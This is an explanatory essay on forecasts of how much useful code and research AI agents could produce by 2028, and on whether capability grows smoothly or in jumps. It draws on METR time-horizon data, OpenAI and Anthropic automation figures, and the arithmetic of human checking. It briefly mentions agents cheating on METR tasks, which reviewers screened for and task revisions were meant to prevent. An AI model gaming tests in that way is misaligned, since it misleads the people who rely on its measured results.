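# How much useful work AI could produce by 2028, and whether its abilities grow smoothly or in jumps

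## What is being forecast for 2028, and what counts as a jump

Forecasters disagree about how much useful software and research AI systems will produce by 2028. They also disagree about whether the systems' abilities grow smoothly, in which case past trends are a decent guide to the next few years, or in sudden steps that no one could have predicted from past trends. The same people argue about both questions, often using the same charts, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to the other.

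The systems at issue are AI agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a file editor and a command line. An agent works in a loop, writing code, running it, reading the result and choosing the next step until it finishes or gives up. At the end of 2026, agents write and debug programs, run machine-learning experiments and watch over training runs, the long computations that produce new models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post about work inside the company, describes researchers who use agents all day, often several at once. OpenAI believes it now has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and the agents' record is uneven. According to later OpenAI figures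 in Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents finish 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model.

The argument took shape in 2023, in exchanges such as a published dialogue between the forecasters Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. At that time 2028 was five years away, and trends offered some evidence about it but could rule out few views. In December 2026 it is one to two years away, and companies have tied plans to it. OpenAI, for example, aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

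### Capability, output and useful output

"What AI can do" can refer to three quantities. Capability is what a system can do at least once, under good conditions. Output is how much it produces. Useful output is the part that a competent person would keep and use after checking it, such as a code change, a program, an experiment, a proof or a paper.

Total output, useful output and the difficulty of the problems an AI can solve can grow at different rates. Suppose an agent writes 100 code changes a day and a reviewer keeps 20. Its successor writes 300 and the reviewer keeps 30. Output has tripled and useful output has risen by half, but the reviewer has three times as much to read. The hardest problem the successor can solve may be no harder than before.

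Most of the striking numbers from AI companies describe output, or the share of work that AI performs. OpenAI says its agents do three days' work for every one that its human researchers do, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI's November follow-up, lists lines of code changed and research experiments among the company's outputs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. That figure is one of the measures proposed in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and it describes who does the work rather than how many good results the work produces. OpenAI expects the overall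 pace of research to rise more slowly than its counts of code and experiments, because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

A small test by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, shows how wide the gap between output and useful work can be. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score them. The researchers considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review.

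### Time horizon, doubling time and capability index

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, the most quoted measure of capability in this debate. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that the agent is predicted to complete with a given success rate, usually 50%.

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow person is less likely to dominate. METR researcher David Rein gave examples in the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Guessing from file names which file holds a password takes seconds. Writing a 20- or 30-line script to process a small data file takes an experienced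 data scientist a few minutes. Repairing a neural network whose internal representations of words are in scrambled order takes a machine-learning engineer roughly eight hours.

Next the agent attempts every task, six times each in METR's usual procedure, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. One way to write it is

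p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a task takes a human, p(t) is the agent's predicted chance of success, β sets how steeply that chance falls, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half whatever β is. Take a made-up agent with h = 5 hours and β = 0.6. The formula gives it about an 80% chance on a half-hour task and about a 20% chance on a fifty-hour one. So the same agent has a 50% horizon of five hours and an 80% horizon of thirty minutes, and a headline with either number in it would be accurate.

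Doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to double. If the horizon rises from 30 minutes to two hours in 14 months, it has doubled twice, so the doubling time is seven months. METR (2026), in a January revision of its task suite, estimated a similar long-run doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, though recent doublings have been faster.

Estimates of the doubling time are more robust than estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human timings included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a plausible systematic error in the timings shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is because if every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor as well, so the ratio between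 an old model's horizon and a new one's doesn't change. An error that grows with task length would not cancel out.

A capability index combines many benchmarks, or fixed sets of test problems, into a single score. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, recurs in this debate. It places models on one scale even when they were tested on different benchmarks. Its points have no everyday unit like hours, so forecasters mostly care about how fast the score rises. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic. In that assessment, capabilities as measured by the ECI had advanced since October 2025 at about twice the earlier rate, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times.

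### What a time horizon does not mean

A five-hour horizon describes how hard a task is for a human, not how long the agent works alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks, not as one thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

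The 50% is also easy to misread as the chance of success on every task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so retrying helps with some tasks but not others.

The human in the comparison is someone like a new hire or a freelancer, who knows little about the project. An employee who knows the codebase would often be much faster. METR's standard tasks also come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results quickly and cheaply. Horizons can be very different for other kinds of work. METR (2026), a January note by one of the original paper's main authors, gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires viewing and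 operating a computer screen.

According to the same note, people cannot hand over every task shorter than the horizon to AI, which is the point that matters most for 2028. Some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, particularly where mistakes are serious and hard to spot. Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of automation, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take a person longer to fix.

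Finally, the numbers are rough. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's test suite was running short of tasks long enough to measure these models. Of the 31 long tasks in the January 2026 suite, METR had human timings for only five, and by May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

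### Continuous progress, jumps and acceleration

Progress is continuous when each new system is only modestly better than the last on the measure in question, so that past trends predict it. A jump, or discontinuity, is a single step worth several years of progress at the earlier rate. Acceleration is a lasting rise in the rate itself. Here are three invented time horizons, in hours, which begin identically:

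| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous progress at a steady rate | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Jump | 1 | 2 | 4 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| Acceleration without a jump | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |

In the jump series, one new system raises the horizon from 4 hours to 64, and growth then returns to its old pace of one doubling a year. The jump is four doublings, or four years of progress at that pace. In the acceleration series, the horizon starts doubling twice a year and continues at that rate. If developers release a new model every three months, each model's horizon is only about 1.4 times as long as the previous model's.

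Both series end at 256 hours, but the error appears differently for a forecaster who, in year 2, extends the old trend and expects 8, 16 and 32 hours over the next three years. With the jump, the forecast becomes too low by a factor of eight all at once. With the acceleration, it is too low by a factor of two in year 3, four in year 4 and eight in year 5, so the forecaster has time to notice the error as it grows.

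"Fast" and "discontinuous" are therefore separate claims. If a horizon grew tenfold every year (1, 10, 100, 1,000 hours), its growth would be extremely fast but continuous, since anyone could predict the next value by extending the line. Slow progress can also contain a jump. A quantity that grows 10% a year, except for one year in which it gains five years' worth of growth, might run 1.00, 1.10, 1.21, 1.95, 2.14, 2.36. The step from 1.21 to 1.95 is a discontinuity, yet after five years the quantity is still less than two and a half times its starting value.

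Actual growth in the time horizon has accelerated mildly. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the horizon's doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By that measure, progress had become roughly 50% faster. He saw no very large jumps, despite several training runs much bigger than any before.

The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is harder to classify. The estimated horizon rose from about five hours to about twelve in two and a half months. At the long-run rate of one doubling every 196 days, that increase would take about eight months, so it was fast but far short of a jump. If the true horizon for Opus 4.6 were 66 hours, the top of its interval, the increase would equal two years of progress at that rate.

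The arithmetic also assumes that every doubling represents equal progress, which may be false. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Whether something counts as a jump depends on the measure, so a claim about jumps is hard to test unless it names the measure.

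### The main views

On how much useful output AI will produce by 2028, there are two main answers:

- It will be large. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, holds a strong version. In November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.
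- Useful output will lag well behind output and test scores. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with company data on real work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times longer than the one for work inside OpenAI and 41 times longer than the one for Google.

On the shape of progress there are three:

- It is smooth. Many small improvements add up, no single one matters very much, and the trend carries on.
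- It comes in jumps. Some abilities appear only once the last missing piece is in place, and one system then leaps ahead of everything before it.
- It can become very fast without a jump. The usual mechanism is a research feedback loop, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems.

The two lists cover different questions, so a person can hold one view from each. Someone might expect a jump in ability in 2027 but doubt that it will produce much useful work by 2028, because people need time to check the results and put them to use. Someone else might expect steady progress to be enough for agents to do a great deal of useful research by then.

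*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates two claims that are usually made together. The first is that AI will soon automate AI research, and the second is that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. METR's findings at Anthropic made Davidson much more confident in the first claim but only moderately more confident in the second, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress.

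## The case that AI will produce large amounts of useful code and research by 2028

The argument that AI will produce a lot of useful code and research by 2028 rests on two predictions, that agents will complete much longer tasks than they can today and that developers will run a great many of them at once. Both must hold. A thousand agents that can each manage an hour of work could fix a thousand small bugs, but they couldn't repair a complex system in which every fix reveals a new problem that only makes sense to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A single agent that could make that repair would still do only one worker's share, so producing a lot of such work would take many agents.

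People who make this argument also point to OpenAI and Anthropic, where agents already do a good deal of the research work.

### Longer tasks

METR has published three main estimates of how fast time horizons are growing, each using a different set of tasks. In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching around 50 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They attributed the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at recovering from mistakes, reasoning and using tools. If the trend continued and also held for real software work, AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years.

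The paper's 170 tasks included only 14 that would take a person eight hours or more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released in January, raised the total to 228 and the number of long tasks to 31. METR added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and revised 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring was faulty or agents could easily cheat.

On the new tasks, the doubling time since 2019 is still about seven months, although that figure relies on the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not retest. Recent growth looks faster. For models released since 2023, the doubling time is 131 days (about 4.3 months) on the new tasks, compared with 165 days on the old ones. For models released since 2024, it is 89 days (about 2.9 months) on the new tasks, compared with 109 days on the old ones.

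Some of that difference comes from the choice of tasks. On the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These changes make the trend steeper even though the models are the same. The uncertainty ranges for the doubling time since 2023 also overlap, at 129 to 211 days on the old tasks and 107 to 161 days on the new ones.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Their update includes longer tasks, so it has more tasks that the strongest models can fail.

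Fithian found that tasks hardly get harder for AI systems as their length goes from 2 minutes to 30, which is one reason to doubt the faster trend. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in 2023, so any trend that starts with GPT-4 includes this easy stretch. A trend that starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, avoids it, because that model has a horizon of 60 minutes on the January tasks. A year later, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, according to the estimate that Cotra reported. That is about 3.6 doublings in twelve months, or one every 3.3 months. The doubling time would be five months if the true figure for Opus 4.6 were at the bottom of its interval (5.3 hours), and two months if it were at the top (66 hours). So growth has probably been faster than one doubling every seven months, even without the easy stretch.

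The horizons themselves are much less certain, partly because METR has timed people on few of the long tasks. Adding more long tasks lowered the top of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

The human timings could also be wrong in ways that affect the trend. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. He could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, typical experts would need longer for those tasks than the people METR timed, and true growth would be faster than the published trend.

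### Extending the trend to 2028

If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, then after m months it is

H = H₀ × 2^(m/d)

Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the different doubling times give these results, in hours of human work:

| Doubling time | Based on | February 2028 | February 2028, starting from 5.3 to 66 hours | December 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Models since 2019, March 2025 paper | 130 | 57 to 710 | 350 |
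| 4.3 months | Models since 2023, January 2026 tasks | 580 | 250 to 3,200 | 2,900 |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | 1,200 | 540 to 6,700 | 8,400 |
| 2.9 months | Models since 2024, January 2026 tasks | 3,600 | 1,600 to 20,000 | 39,000 |

At 40 hours a week, 130 hours is a little over three weeks and 1,200 hours is about seven months. The ranges cover only the uncertainty in the starting point, so the total uncertainty is wider.

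The difference between the rows may not matter much. A month of full-time work is about 170 hours, and few single code changes or experiments take one person longer than that. The horizon passes 170 hours in spring 2027 if it doubles every 3.6 months, and in spring 2028 if it doubles every seven. On either trend, agents would have at least an even chance of success on most self-contained software tasks before the end of 2028.

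Extrapolating from METR's newest figure to 8,400 hours, or about four working years, requires further assumptions. The 12-hour starting point comes from the January tasks and the 3.6-month doubling time from the November ones, so the calculation assumes that both sets measure the same thing. It also assumes that a four-year horizon has a clear meaning. METR pointed out in a January note that all the tasks in its suite are self-contained, whereas most jobs that take people months require collaboration. None involves going back and forth with a person. METR therefore can't say whether an AI with a three-year horizon could run a three-year project alone, or only with the feedback a manager would normally give.

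The pace could also slow. Some of the recent growth probably comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts at tasks. Companies could expand this training very quickly while it used a small share of their computing power, but not once it uses a large share. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months until the end of 2026 and then returned to its old pace of doubling every seven months, it would still reach about 330 hours in February 2028 and nearly 900 in December 2028, so the argument would still hold.

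There is an argument that growth will eventually get faster instead. A system that could do anything a person can do, however long it takes the person, would have an infinite time horizon. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so the doublings would eventually have to come closer and closer together. In its note, METR accepts that this is a good argument but says there is little data on how the speed-up would go. METR found that steady doubling fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date.

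A 50% chance of success is too low for a lot of work. METR says the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, which suggests that the 80% horizon grows about as fast but reaches any given length later. If the 80% horizon is one fifth as long as the 50% horizon, it is 2.3 doublings behind, or about eight months at the fast rate and sixteen at the slow one.

### Many copies

Training a person takes decades and produces one worker. Training a model is very expensive, but the developer can then run as many copies as its chips allow, and the developer will have a lot of chips because it needed them for training.

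A rough calculation shows how many copies this could mean. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they contain adjustable numbers called parameters. For each token of training data, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Running the finished model takes only the first two. For a model with N parameters and D tokens of training data:

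- training the model takes about 6 × N × D operations
- running it takes about 2 × N operations per token.

Dividing the first quantity by the second gives 3D, so the computing power used to train the model could process three times as many tokens as the training data contained. N cancels out, so this holds for models of any size.

Suppose a developer trained a model on 30 trillion tokens over 90 days. In another 90 days, the same chips could process 90 trillion tokens, or 11.6 million per second. In practice, chips are less efficient at running models than at training them, because a model writes one token at a time and the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. If they are one fifth as efficient, the total is 2.3 million tokens per second. The chips could then run about 46,000 copies of an agent continuously, with each copy using 50 tokens per second.

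This estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. Agents that keep rereading long files use more computing power than the estimate allows for. But reinforcement learning increases the computing power needed for training, so a developer that relies on it heavily will have more chips left over to run copies.

By the end of 2028 the number of copies could be much higher. The computing power used for training has grown three- to fourfold per year, so a tenfold increase in two years would be near the low end of the trend. With ten times the chips, the developer could run 460,000 copies of the same model. If it instead trained a larger model and split the extra computing power evenly between parameters and data, each would grow by a factor of about 3.2. It could then run about 150,000 copies of the larger model.

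No developer would use all its chips this way, since it also has to serve customers, run experiments and train the next model. But the argument holds with far fewer copies. Suppose only a tenth of today's 46,000 agents work on the company's own research. Running around the clock, those 4,600 agents do almost 14,000 eight-hour workdays every day. If an agent gets only as much done in an hour as a person does, and a competent reviewer would keep only a tenth of its work, the agents would still produce as much useful work each day as almost 1,400 people.

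But someone or something has to find that tenth. If a person needs half an hour to check each agent-workday, checking would occupy more than 850 people full time. It would occupy far fewer if tests or a proof checker can do most of it. The useful output to expect from many copies therefore depends heavily on how much of the work consists of verifiable tasks, whose results can be checked quickly and cheaply.

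More copies also allow more attempts at the same task, but the benefit is limited because the attempts are not independent. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. If it had an even chance on each of the rest, four attempts would raise the share it solved at least once from 50% to about 65%, compared with 94% if every attempt had an independent 50% chance. No number of attempts could raise that share above about 67%, so extra copies can't fully make up for a short horizon.

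### OpenAI's targets

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having its research intern by September 2026. In its September post, OpenAI said it had met that goal and was making strong progress towards the automated researcher it wants by March 2028. That researcher is meant to advance both deep learning and alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend).

OpenAI's definition of an intern covers some tasks that take a few days but gives no success rate. To see how often its researchers' coding agents completed their assigned tasks, OpenAI had another AI agent judge the results. OpenAI sorted the tasks by how long each would take a person and left out those with unclear outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the six months before the post, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still required a person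 to step in at least once.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. An agent that fails almost two thirds of these longer tasks can't be relied on to finish one that takes several days. OpenAI has met its definition only in the sense that its agents sometimes do such work with people steering them. That is roughly what one would expect of an intern, but much less than one would expect of a researcher.

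Still, the rate of improvement supports the case for 2028. Success rates can't exceed 100%, so the odds (successes per failure) are easier to extrapolate. In seven months, the odds grew by a factor of 3.6 for four-to-eight-hour tasks, from 0.15 to 0.54, and by a factor of 2.9 for two-to-four-hour tasks. If they keep multiplying at those rates, agents will complete about 92% of tasks in both groups on their own by March 2028. This extrapolation uses only two points, and the mix of tasks may change as researchers hand over harder work. But it is based on work that researchers actually wanted done, unlike METR's horizons.

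Until June 2026, the agents ran for fewer total hours than the people in OpenAI's research organisation worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of computing a day, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, those rates come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million.

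These figures measure agent time and cost, not useful work. Changes in OpenAI's internal technical support are better evidence that the work is useful. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers troubleshoot their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. The number of posts in one of the main support channels fell too, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions have not moved to another channel run by people. If the agents' answers were usually bad, researchers would presumably have gone back to asking their colleagues.

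The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, but this is harder to interpret because OpenAI's computing power had grown considerably too. The use of agents grew in every category of research work between January and August, though they still do very little high-level planning.

The comparison with human workdays also suggests that chips do not yet limit the number of agents. In a hypothetical research organisation of 1,000 people, 3.1 agent-workdays per person would come to 3,100 a day, far below the 14,000 that a tenth of the chips could supply in the earlier example. If that example is roughly right, OpenAI could run many more agents on its research, provided its staff could find enough suitable tasks and keep up with the results.

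All these projections assume that no one deliberately slows down. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after a security incident, and in August it restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments. The share of chips going to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, but researchers offset about 85% of the drop by shifting work to other models. Restricting one model may therefore delay research less than it first appears to, but a company-wide or industry-wide halt could easily delay the March 2028 target.

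### Anthropic's automation figures

Anthropic's figures are more striking but harder for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as before. That estimate is better evidence of useful research than counts of code or agent hours, because it measures the models the research produced. Lifland and colleagues report METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If that is right, a lot of the AI's research work must already be useful.

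Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI's effect on researchers' speed must be much larger than its effect on overall progress. Progress depends on more computing power for training as well as better algorithms, and researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra roughly estimates that researchers must now work ten times as fast to double the overall pace. Anthropic staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it may soon meet its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research.

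The main weakness of this evidence is that the public can't see most of it. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. The public part of the case rests mostly on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

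Anthropic also tracks how much of its AI research and development Claude leads, and put the share at 26%. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Benjamin Todd extrapolated from the company's data and projected that Claude would lead its internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The AI Futures Project used the same kind of extrapolation and expects a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027.

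The 26% is hard to reconcile with the twelvefold speed-up. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole would take 74% as long as before, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. To get a twelvefold speed-up this way, Claude would have to take over about 92% of the work. So either Claude also greatly speeds up the work it doesn't lead, or the staff are overestimating how much it helps them.

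By the same arithmetic, the last few percent add the most to the speed-up. Going from 26% to 50% would raise it from 1.35 times to 2, while going from 90% to 95% would raise it from 10 times to 20. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. If so, early progress on the easier tasks may be a poor guide to how quickly AI will take over the rest.

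## The case that useful output will grow much more slowly than output

The steps that AI takes over last may also determine how useful the rest of its work is. Writing a program, proof or paper is only part of producing something useful. Someone also has to choose what to work on and check whether the result is good, and then other people have to use it. If AI makes the writing nearly effortless but does little for the other steps, agents could produce a hundred times as much in 2028 as they do now while useful output only doubles or triples.

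Someone who believes this can accept both the growth in time horizons and the thousands of copies, but disagree about how much of the copies' output people will keep.

### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. By "normal" they mean that people and institutions will absorb AI about as fast as they absorbed earlier general-purpose technologies. Organisations adopt AI products more slowly than developers improve AI methods or build products with them. Factory owners, for example, needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because they first had to rearrange their buildings and their workers' jobs around them.

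Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a growing share of human work to be instructing and supervising AI systems. If they are right, human attention will limit useful output more than computing power will.

The analogy with electricity is weakest for AI companies. A company that builds agents can use them on its own research as soon as they work, without waiting for customers or regulators. So useful output could grow quickly inside a few companies while most of the economy changes slowly, and both sides would find evidence for their view.

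Kapoor still expects open-ended work to be hard for AI. In November 2026 he welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models did badly on the open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America.

Ege Erdil also expects slow progress, but for other reasons. In the 2023 dialogue with Cotra and Kokotajlo, his median forecast was that AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs was about 40 years away, compared with 13 years for Cotra and 4 for Kokotajlo. By spring 2025 he expected AI that could fully replace a remote worker around 2045. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he argued that AI still lacked many abilities that people take for granted because they find them easy, and that extra research labour would not speed up AI progress much without more computing power for experiments. Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, Erdil expects AI to eventually make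 the economy grow explosively. He made his 2045 estimate before seeing what agents did in 2026.

### The arithmetic of checking

Suppose a share p of an agent's outputs is good enough to keep, and a person needs c hours to check each one. Finding one good output takes 1/p checks on average, so each useful output costs

c / p

hours of human time.

| Share of outputs worth keeping (p) | Human time per useful output if a check takes 1 hour | If a check takes 6 minutes |
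|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 hours | 12 minutes |
| 0.2 | 5 hours | 30 minutes |
| 0.05 | 20 hours | 2 hours |

If checking an output takes an hour and only one in twenty is good, a person who could do the task in ten hours should do it without the agent, even if the agent is free.

The formula also implies that people with H hours a week for checking can get at most H × p / c useful outputs a week from the agents. With 40 hours, one-hour checks and p = 0.5, that limit is 20, whether the agents write 40 outputs or 4,000.

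Better models raise p, but p can't go above 1. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.5 lifts the ceiling tenfold, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 only doubles it. Once p reaches 1, useful output can grow only if people spend more time checking, each check gets quicker, or each output is worth more.

Longer time horizons could make each output worth more. Suppose an agent writes a change that would take a person an hour, and checking it takes 15 minutes. At p = 0.5, an hour of checking yields two hours' worth of useful work. If the agent instead completes a 170-hour project that takes 20 hours to check, an hour of checking yields more than four hours' worth. But if the project takes 85 hours to check, because the reviewer has to reconstruct most of the reasoning, an hour of checking yields only one hour's worth. So the value of a month-long horizon depends on whether checking time grows more slowly than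 the work, and there is very little data on that.

Automatic checks can change these numbers completely. Suppose a set of tests accepts every good output and wrongly accepts a share f of the bad ones. Among the outputs that pass, the share worth keeping is

p′ = p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

With p = 0.05 and f = 0.05, p′ is about 0.51. A person who looks only at the outputs that pass spends about two hours per useful output instead of twenty, although the agent is no better.

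For formal proofs, f is practically zero. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks every logical step and rejects any proof with a gap, so an agent can fail thousands of times without wasting human time. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended claim and decide whether the theorem is interesting, but both are usually much faster than following a long proof.

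Tests for ordinary code are less dependable, since they catch only the problems that someone thought to test for. A program can pass all of them and still be slow, insecure or so badly organised that it is hard to maintain.

### More code, but not always more useful software

Counting code changes is a poor way to measure useful work. Suppose a company orders its developers to use AI to double their output. They submit twice as many changes, and the share that the company later undoes doesn't rise. That would suggest that the extra changes weren't terrible, but not that they were useful.

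However, a low reversal rate shows only that few changes were bad enough to remove, which is weak evidence that the changes were worth making. When a company sets a target for output, developers have a reason to split their work into smaller changes or to do easy tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

Releases and downloads are closer to what users get, but they miss some useful work. Each release might contain more improvements than before, and download counts leave out a company's internal tools. Downloads also depend on how much time people have to try new software, which AI hasn't increased much. A forecast for 2028 that starts from counts of code or agent hours needs to be lowered, but none of these measures gives a reliable estimate of how much.

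*METR Research Update*, from August 2025, compared working code with usable code by testing early-2025 agents on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents had a fair chance, because they didn't have to install anything first and the discussions about the code were public. They often wrote code that worked but that the projects could not easily use as it stood, because it had too few tests, broke the formatting rules or was poor in other ways.

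Counting the code that passed its tests would have overstated p in the formula, but eighteen tasks are too few to estimate by how much. The result is also more than a year old, and some of the faults, such as bad formatting, are among the easiest for a later model or a simple program to fix.

### Whether METR's tasks resemble real work

The main evidence for large useful output by 2028 is the growth of the time horizon, so a lot depends on whether METR's tasks resemble the work people want done. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are so contrived, and the human completion times so poorly measured, that we can learn almost nothing from METR's chart about AI's effect on real work.

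Witkin starts with differences between METR's tasks and real work that METR listed in the original paper. The tasks are scored automatically and don't involve teamwork. A single mistake doesn't cause failure on most of them, few require careful use of a limited resource, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it. METR rated its tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness" that are common in real work. No model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

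His more serious criticism concerns the human timings. For the main set of tasks, METR recruited people largely through its employees' professional contacts, and Witkin estimates that it got about three successful timings per task. METR paid these people by the hour and gave a speed bonus only to the fastest person on each task. On problems from METR's own code, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than they were. A task that takes a contractor five hours might take the right employee less than an hour.

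Defenders of the chart usually reply that such errors affect all the timings equally, so the horizons may be wrong but the doubling time is right. Witkin points out that the error may be larger for long tasks, because short tasks leave less room to save time. Suppose the horizon rises from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, doubling every four months. If experts would be 5 times faster than the contractors on the one-hour tasks and 18 times faster on the 16-hour tasks, the horizon in expert time rises only from 12 minutes to 53, doubling every 7.4 months. This is an extreme case, and METR's comparison doesn't show that experts' speed advantage grows with task length in this way.

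Witkin expected the small number of timings to make the horizons enormously uncertain, but in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, accounting for it widened their intervals by only 14%. That calculation can't detect a bias that all of METR's recruits share, however, or show whether experts would save more time on long tasks. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the error would go the other way.

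Kwa and colleagues found that agents were worse at messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. The 30% ceiling comes from models released by early 2025. Both points suggest that agents' performance on messy work is improving, but is some time behind their performance on clean work.

METR is also least able to measure how well AI does long tasks, the ability that matters most for 2028. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that real tasks often connect to other tasks, that their goals can shift along the way, and that people may disagree about whether they were done well. These problems matter more for a project of several months than for one of several hours. Timing people on long projects is also expensive. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, a single attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs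 to make one.

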